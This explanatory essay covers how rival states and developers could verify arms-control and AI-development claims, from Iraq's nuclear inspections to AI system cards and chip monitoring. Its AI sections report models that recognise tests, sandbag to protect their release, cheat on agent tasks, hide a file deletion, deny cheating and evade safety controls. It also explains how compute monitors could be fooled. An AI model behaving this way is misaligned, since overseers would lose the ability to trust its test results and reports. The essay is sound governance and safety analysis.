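Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year and found no material missing. Most governments took this as a sign that Iraq was complying. But Iraq was enriching uranium in buildings it had not declared, some in the same complex the inspectors visited. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a crash plan to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel before inspectors could notice.

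Iraq came very close to having nuclear weapons, according to Coe and Vaynman, and outsiders learned how close only because it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had correctly found that Iraq's declared material was in place, but governments also wanted to know whether Iraq had declared everything, which the inspections did not show. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work.

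Governments then made the opposite mistake. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes continued. Analysts had almost no direct evidence, but they did not expect to find any because Iraq had hidden so much before.

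Invented numbers show how this reasoning works. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has an active programme and thinks a search would find it only 20% of the time. An empty search lowers the estimate only to 76%. Now suppose Iraq also obstructs the inspectors, which the analyst thinks it would do 90% of the time if it had a programme. The estimate rises to 94% if the analyst thinks an Iraq without one would obstruct 20% of the time, but only to 78% if the analyst thinks it would obstruct 80% of the time.

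Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had strong reasons to obstruct weapons inspections even if it had no weapons to hide. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons work and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman reject an older explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and much against it.

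The error contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion and the conflict that followed killed more than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Coe and Vaynman say that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is doubtful, because inspectors returned in late 2002 with much wider access and found no active programmes, and the United States invaded anyway. By then, the US government may have been too sure of its view for any realistic inspection to change it.

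### How a track record builds confidence

A single inspection is weak evidence of compliance with a long-lasting agreement, but years without violations may be stronger evidence. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, argues that each member of a treaty will comply only if it expects a certain share of the others to comply. Members base their initial estimate of compliance on the treaty's rules and revise it as violations do or do not appear. Compliance or cheating by some members can therefore lead others to do the same.

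A clean record, whether for one year or several, is evidence of compliance only if monitoring could have caught cheating, but the evidence accumulates over time. A government that starts out 80% sure that its rival is complying would be 87% sure after five years with no violations detected if monitoring has a 10% chance each year of catching a continuing violation, and more than 99% sure if the chance is 60%.

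Kaplow, who published the main finding in 2022, tested the theory on members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. A member's odds of having a secret weapons programme were about twice as high when the number of members with such programmes had risen by one over three years. The treaty's record had a large effect when more than about a quarter of members accepted full inspections, but no significant effect when fewer did.

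These results support the theory less than they seem to. Kaplow counts a violation from the year a programme began, even if nobody else knew about it. Syria's violation counts from 2001, although it became public only after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007. Governments cannot have lost confidence because of violations they had not detected, so something else, such as a shared threat, may explain part of the pattern. The count also seems to include a state's own programme, which would produce some correlation automatically.

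The 1990s only partly fit the theory. South Africa gave up its bombs, Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes, and no country started a new one. But the decade began with the discovery that inspectors had missed Iraq's programme, which should have damaged confidence. Iraq's defeat and the stricter inspections that followed may have mattered more than the inspectors' failure. If so, an agreement can survive the exposure of a violation when its members respond to it.

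### The cases historians cannot see

Treaties have high compliance rates partly because of who joins them. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, points out that states rarely join an institution that would require something they don't intend to do. If 90 of a treaty's 100 members never wanted the weapon it bans, and the treaty restrains half of the other ten, compliance is 95%, but the treaty has changed only five members' behaviour.

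Governments also choose which weapons to limit and when to negotiate. Battleships and missile silos had treaties because rivals could count them, so the success of those treaties is weak evidence of how an agreement on something less visible would fare. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits verified treaties with arguably preventing a worse nuclear arms race. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also negotiated to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration sought military advantage as well as stability. Rivals with such motives might have shown some restraint even with poorer monitoring. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers why adversaries negotiate before considering how to enforce an agreement.

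The list of known violations is also incomplete. Governments sometimes keep a discovery secret because publishing it could reveal their sources or persuade other members that cheating is common. False alarms that led to nothing and violations that nobody found leave little trace. The clearest answers came from unusual events. American investigators could search Iraq because the United States had occupied it, and the Soviet germ programme became fully known as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Nobody has searched the files of a major power that neither lost a war nor collapsed, so nobody knows how many violations such powers have hidden.

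## What an AI evaluation can tell a rival

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Its result applies only to the model the testers had, with the tools and time available to them, just as the early inspections in Iraq covered only what Iraq had declared.

Developers publish many of their evaluation results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. A distrustful rival who sees a favourable result has to ask how often a worse model or a less scrupulous developer would have produced the same result.

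### Capability tests, behaviour tests and safety cases

A capability test is evidence that a model can do something. Anthropic concluded from such tests that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

A behaviour test gives evidence of what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats or deceives its user. To test Mythos 5.1, other AI models ran about 4,100 simulated investigations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

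A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions laid out so that critics can challenge them. Anthropic's risk reports are much like safety cases and rest on numbered claims, such as the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
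| High score on a capability test | The model can do at least this much | How much more it could do |
| Low score on a capability test | These testers could not get the model to do it | Whether others could |
| Good conduct on a behaviour test | Bad conduct is uncommon in situations like the tested ones | Rare failures and unfamiliar situations |
| Safety case | The risk is acceptable if the assumptions hold | Whether they do hold |

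Small errors in a safety case can matter. On 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the text to say that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Rivals could learn of the correction because Anthropic listed changes at the front of the document.

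### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not draw the ability out. A low score therefore can't rule out an ability, though a high score shows that it exists. Drawing out an ability, which testers call *elicitation*, includes finding good instructions, providing tools, allowing enough time and sometimes training the model further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers intend to elicit a model's full abilities so that tests do not underestimate them.

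Thoroughly testing what a model can do takes a lot of resources. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. Their review is evidence that OpenAI's approach was sound, but they did not independently measure the models' abilities.

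The results also depend on which version of a model the rival tests. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 is on general sale and has stricter safeguards. When these safeguards detect a request related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. A rival that bought access to Fable 5.1 and tested its hacking skills would therefore mostly measure those of Opus 4.8. It would miss the skills of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports are the strongest of any model it has released.

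Even a developer with full access to a model can get a puzzling evaluation result. Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and asks it to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic gives one possible reason, which is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations in the test.

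Some tests have also become too easy to be informative. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the model would not dramatically accelerate AI research mainly because staff had used it extensively and found it far from able to replace them. Their experience may be better evidence than an outdated test, but a rival can't check it.

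### What a clean behaviour test can miss

If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 4,000 clean trials, the rate could still be about one in 1,300, which would mean hundreds of incidents in a million uses.

When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, there would be only about a one in three chance of seeing any cases in 4,100 ordinary trials. The simulated investigations should be more likely to find a case because they are designed to look for problems, but how much more likely is unknown.

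Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) that finding no evidence of scheming is not strict evidence that a model isn't scheming. A scheming model pursues its own goals while hiding its abilities or aims. Apollo recommends also testing whether a developer's controls would contain a model whose scheming went undetected. Evidence about controls has an advantage for a rival because it doesn't depend on the model being well behaved.

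### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported it in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference internally but doesn't show whether they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

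Training can make models more likely to recognize that they are being evaluated. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that showed this awareness, but it still rose during a short period of training. Hobbhahn expects the same at any developer that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks.

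The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 and quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An AI investigator used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and a second AI judged whether the model's belief that it was being tested had affected a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

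According to cheema, Anthropic did not report whether these choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. Either is possible, since Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model privately treated a situation as a test and behaved well, and others in which it thought the setting was fake and did something unauthorised anyway. A rival therefore can't correct a published result by assuming that test awareness always improves a model's behaviour.

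In one small experiment, a model cheated less when told that its behaviour was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding that statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate is less reliable evidence about Fable 5.2 than about Fable 5.1.

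### Sandbagging by the model or its developer

Sandbagging means scoring below true ability on purpose. By 2025, Apollo could cite cases of models doing this in tests. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark model later sandbagged in an Apollo test to protect its chances of release, and its written reasoning named Apollo and METR. The model mentioned being tested more often than any other Apollo had seen.

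Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 500 transcripts of biological and chemical tests and 300 of hacking tests. An AI grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. If sandbagging had occurred in even 1% of such tests, a sample of 800 would almost certainly have included some. The grader is the weaker part of the evidence, because it might not recognise sandbagging. Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and it covered the model's written output but not its internal activity.

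A rival also has to consider sandbagging by the developer. Developers want high scores on tests of coding and research because high scores sell the product. They may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score can oblige them to add costly safeguards or delay a release. A developer could lower a score just by putting less effort into elicitation, and an outsider could hardly tell this from an honest failure. When a system card reports both impressive coding scores and reassuring weapons scores, a rival should put more trust in the coding scores.

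### What a manipulated pass is worth

In the earlier example of a free test, competitor A would hold back only if it was at least 60% sure that its rival would too. A pass raised its confidence from 50% to 75%, and the test was worth 0.45.

Suppose that selective reporting or manipulation raises the pass rate of unrestrained programmes from 30% to 60%, while restrained ones still pass 90% of the time. A's belief after a pass is now

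(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

This is exactly A's threshold, because holding back after a pass has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as racing. The test is therefore worth nothing. If unrestrained programmes pass with probability *q*, the test is worth 0.9 − 1.5*q* until that reaches zero, so each increase of 10 percentage points in *q* lowers its value by 0.15.

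A fail lowers A's belief in its rival's restraint to 20%, but A would have raced without the test anyway. The manipulated test could still help a more trusting competitor. One that began 70% sure of restraint would hold back without a test and race after a fail, so the manipulated test would be worth 0.22 to it, compared with 0.49 for the honest test.

A rival that doesn't know about the manipulation can do worse than one with no test. If A believed that unrestrained programmes passed 30% of the time when they really passed 80%, it would keep holding back after every pass. Its average payoff would be 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, compared with 0 if it always raced.

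Doubt about a test can also make it worthless even when it is sound. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that the test can be manipulated so that unrestrained programmes pass 90% of the time. A then expects them to pass 60% of the time overall, and ignores the result. If an outsider that A trusted could establish whether the test was sound, A would use the result when it was, and the arrangement would be worth 0.225. Examining the test can therefore be valuable to a rival even if nobody runs it again.

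### What an outside comparison can distinguish

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

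| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

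Gray Swan ran the same scenarios on every model and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. Large gaps in the table therefore probably reflect real differences in how the models behave on such tasks. Small gaps are less certain because each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the rest would score 4%. One scenario could explain the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

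The scores are much more informative about individual models than about their developers. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a rival that used one model's score to predict another's could be badly wrong. A low score also does not distinguish a model that is honest in general from one that recognised the test.

Other testers got different results. Gray Swan's scores for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are identical, but on peralice's benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. When peralice looked more closely, the two models seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often, and differed mainly in how they behaved in obvious traps. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier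 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

People disagree about what counts as cheating, so a published cheating rate means little to a rival without the rules the model was given. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test in which OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 attempts, although the instructions said that the test measured its own ability. Hoang then added a definition of "own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, and it used the program in none of five attempts. The model was the same, so a rival comparing the two results would learn about the effect of the instructions.

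Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers testing services to the kind of developers it ranks. This isn't evidence of bias, and using the same scenarios for every developer makes favouritism harder, but a rival that had never dealt with the company would want to know about it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Gray Swan tests released models, but a developer may have better unreleased ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell.

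*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives scores on the company's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mythos 5, the strongest Mythos model then released, scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could completely replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5 was about 35 points short of that mark, while Model 2 was only about 22 points short. A rival could not have discovered this difference by testing released models.

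The disclosure was also out of date when Anthropic published it on 14 August, because it covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz says such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Rivals care especially about whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI, because that could turn a small lead into a large one. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. It leaves many of those measures out of its public reports because it considers them sensitive, and it admits that they would be slow to register a very recent change. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

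A few days later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the decision. An estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 can't settle whether the pace has doubled, so a careful evaluator and a careful developer could disagree about the same evidence. A rival that has seen neither the measures nor the models has to allow for both possibilities.

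### Which findings a rival should believe

A developer rarely gains by inventing failures, so a rival can believe an admission without trusting the developer. Anthropic reported in its August risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for 11 months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". These statements are much stronger evidence than a favourable test result would be.

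Admitting a broken filter makes a developer look careless, but disclosing a powerful unreleased model is not clearly against the developer's interest, because it may impress investors or discourage competitors. A developer could also admit a minor fault so that readers assume it has nothing worse to report.

A rival needs the least trust when it can run the test itself. Anyone can buy access to a released model, and a rival can use an open model's weights to try to elicit its worst behaviour. Reproducing a test works less well for models sold with safeguards, such as Fable 5.1, and not at all for internal models. It also requires the test to be public, which conflicts with Gray Swan's reason for keeping its scenarios private. Competing states could design tests together. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* proposes this for military uses of AI, but warns that states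 may hide systems that perform badly, or refuse to take part for fear of revealing their capabilities.

Outside evaluators can test models that a rival can't reach. The UK AI Security Institute argues that independent evaluations are more credible because the testers have no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to examine. But outside evaluators' access is limited. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model was probably better than any public one but probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also used a source it could not disclose, and it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

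A rival has to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence the rival will never see. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a confidential supplement that included some results of its monitoring for faster AI research. METR also considered five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, listed an arrangement for outside testing in which evaluators could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

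Companies that share an evaluator can reasonably give its test of a competitor's unreleased model more weight than the competitor's own score. Hostile governments may not trust the evaluator. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it. A foreign government can't tell how hard it is to pass an evaluation under that framework, so it would learn little from hearing that an American model had passed.

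## Ways to verify a rival's claims and what they expose

A government that doesn't trust a foreign evaluator needs evidence it can check for itself. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that a rival can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which broadly rely on infrastructure (physical evidence from chips and buildings), proof (calculations that confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it) and oversight (people with access). They conclude that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

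The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what purpose, which they think are about a year away. David (in Somerville)'s *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, found that tools for checking what chips compute are not ready. A pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. These estimates are compatible because finding out where a chip is is much easier than finding out what it is doing.

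| Method | What it shows | What it would miss | What else it reveals | Speed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy records | Large buildings that use a lot of power | Small or disguised sites, and any site's purpose | Locations of sensitive sites | Often before a large site opens | Satellites in use; energy records need local cooperation |
| Chip counts and declarations | Who owns chips and, in some cases, where they are | Untraced older chips, and what any chip does | How much computing a state could mobilise | As chips are sold or moved | Partial |
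| Workload monitors | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Work on unmonitored chips | The timing of experiments, and technical bottlenecks | Seconds to a day | Prototypes and simulations |
| Confidential computing | That a particular program ran on particular data | Anything that ran elsewhere | Little, if the hardware is secure | As the program runs | Available for small jobs |
| Outside testing | How one model performs | Other models and later versions | The model's weaknesses, and the tests | Days to weeks | In use, but not between hostile states |
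| Whistle-blowers | Orders, plans and secret projects | Projects whose staff stay silent | Anything the person knows | Unpredictable | Possible wherever staff can speak safely |

### Finding data centres and counting chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by how much access they need from the suspected state. Satellite imagery needs none, and it can show the cooling equipment of a large data centre. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an image classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

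Electricity records show a large, constant load, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters draw power in the same way, and the rival state may control the utility that keeps the records. The records also don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hides them. If a state does hide its sites, analysts cannot rule out secret ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

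Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, roughly the most a secret cluster could contain. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has found the data centres for just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

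New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only need to search for chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors under an agreement are most likely to fail at finding hidden sites, especially as smaller sites become capable of dangerous work.

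### Checking what the chips are doing

While a large model is being trained, the chips stop calculating about once a second to exchange results, and the data centre's power use dips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that checks for this pattern. With a 1% false alarm rate, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day.

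In small training experiments, that disguise also increased the computing needed to produce an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same held at full scale, a secret project that needed 12 months would take about two to almost four years on the same chips, giving rivals much longer to respond. However, the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm.

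Verification is faster with a sensor on a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work, then flagged readings that differed. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. But inspectors rarely need an answer within seconds when a secret project takes months. They could wait until many chips had shown the same pattern for hours, and ignore isolated alarms. Even a genuine alarm would show only that the chip was doing undeclared work, which might be harmless.

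The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness, because inspectors have to make it on the rival's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarms. Inspectors would notice if they left out one kind of permitted work, because the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor by running work they know to be forbidden.

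Power readings are weaker evidence of how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a chip could do without using more power than its declared work might explain. In the worst case, it was 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in some number formats than in others. With the strictest additional checks, such as re-running the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would still allow hidden work equal to 5,900 chips running constantly.

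Re-running work requires a trustworthy record of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures an AI cluster's network traffic so that inspectors can check it later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which the operator commits to its records before inspectors choose a random sample to examine on isolated computers. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

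All these instruments cover only the chips inspectors attach them to. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running an existing model takes relatively few chips. To learn what a rival was using its models for, inspectors would therefore have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster.

### Testing a model whose weights stay private

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip, which can certify what ran there. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains how rivals could use this kind of technique. One state runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other state the result. The other state can be certain that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data.

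The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this possible today for less sensitive work on recent Nvidia chips, at a limited scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious because the versions it reviewed did not cover jobs spread over several chips, and leading developers train models on hundreds or thousands. China would also have to trust a certificate from an American chip. The Oxford scheme would address this with simple devices made only for verification and a data centre that both sides had checked.

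The same technique could let an outsider test a model while its owner kept the weights private. A rival would also want proof that the tested model was the one in use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this among the claims that verification tools could support. Amodo makes such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditing the whole company rather than one model, including models it uses internally, and grading audits by what they can and cannot conclude. The grades would help a rival see what an auditor had left unexamined.

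Trust in the testers is also a political problem. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong objects in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions write most of the standards for American models and that outsiders often can't tell who carried out an assessment. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets government bodies check AI companies' claims, but a foreign government would have to trust Californian officials. *Local detours on a narrow path* raises similar doubts about Chinese regulators, who may lack independence, and suggests a partial precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside national agencies.

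Joint testing could expose both sides' secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests of a model's ability to help make weapons involve sensitive information that could leak to the other side. Such arrangements are difficult even between American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*.

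### Whistle-blowers

An employee can report things that no instrument measures, such as an order to hide a project. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore counts legal protection for whistle-blowers as a verification mechanism. Whistle-blowing can be very slow, however, as it was with the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Small projects also have fewer employees who might talk.

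Whistle-blowers may reveal much more than the violation, and a government can't easily tell whether one is sincere or was sent by its rival to mislead it. But their evidence doesn't depend on the rival's equipment or records, which makes it especially useful alongside technical checks.

### What two clean results leave in doubt

Rivals often want to know whether an AI system is safe, but instruments on chips measure computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for safety because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. Testing a model assesses safety more directly, but shows nothing about models the testers never received.

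Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is restrained, a 20% chance that it is secretly training a forbidden model in a declared data centre, a 20% chance that its declared model is dangerous, and a 10% chance that it has an undeclared data centre. A workload monitor gives a clean result 20% of the time if the rival is secretly training at a declared site, and a model test gives a clean result 20% of the time if the declared model is dangerous. In every other case, each gives a clean result 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

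| Evidence | Restrained | Secret training at a declared site | Dangerous declared model | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Clean workload monitor | 59% | 5% | 24% | 12% |
| Clean model test | 59% | 24% | 5% | 12% |
| Both clean | 73% | 6% | 6% | 15% |

Each method mostly removes the one doubt it tests for, so a clean result from the second method cuts total doubt only from 41% to 27%. Both methods examine only what the rival has declared, so an undeclared site looks more likely after two clean results than before. Even if both methods were perfect, they could raise the government's confidence only to 83%.

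If the government needed 80% confidence to hold back, the two clean results would not be enough. It would also need to find nothing in a search that detects about two in three undeclared sites. Satellites, chip records and informants together might detect that share of large sites, but probably not of small ones.

Methods aimed at the same violation can also fail together. Two monitors that each miss 20% of secret training would together miss 4% if their failures were independent, but 11% if half of each monitor's misses had a shared cause, such as a corrupt inspector. Current sensors and re-run computations both depend on records from the rival's own site, so an independent source such as a satellite or a whistleblower would often add more assurance than another instrument there.

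### Why start with limited checks

Technical preparation can take longer than negotiations allow. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI rivals are unlikely to have that long. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system first, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments want to.

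The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to start developing better verification tools now. It recommends shared hardware for testing, prizes, a fully verifiable data centre, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing without the other side's help. It favours measures that would be useful even if the feared risks never appeared. Better tools would also make a pause cheaper, since data centres could stay open for permitted work.

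Limited checks could be useful even without restrictions on AI development. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, which would make each less likely to be surprised. But a leader that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would lose by giving its rival warning. The checks would also have to work during training, because discovering a run after the rival had copied the finished model would be too late. The two governments have made a more modest start, with a proposed system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

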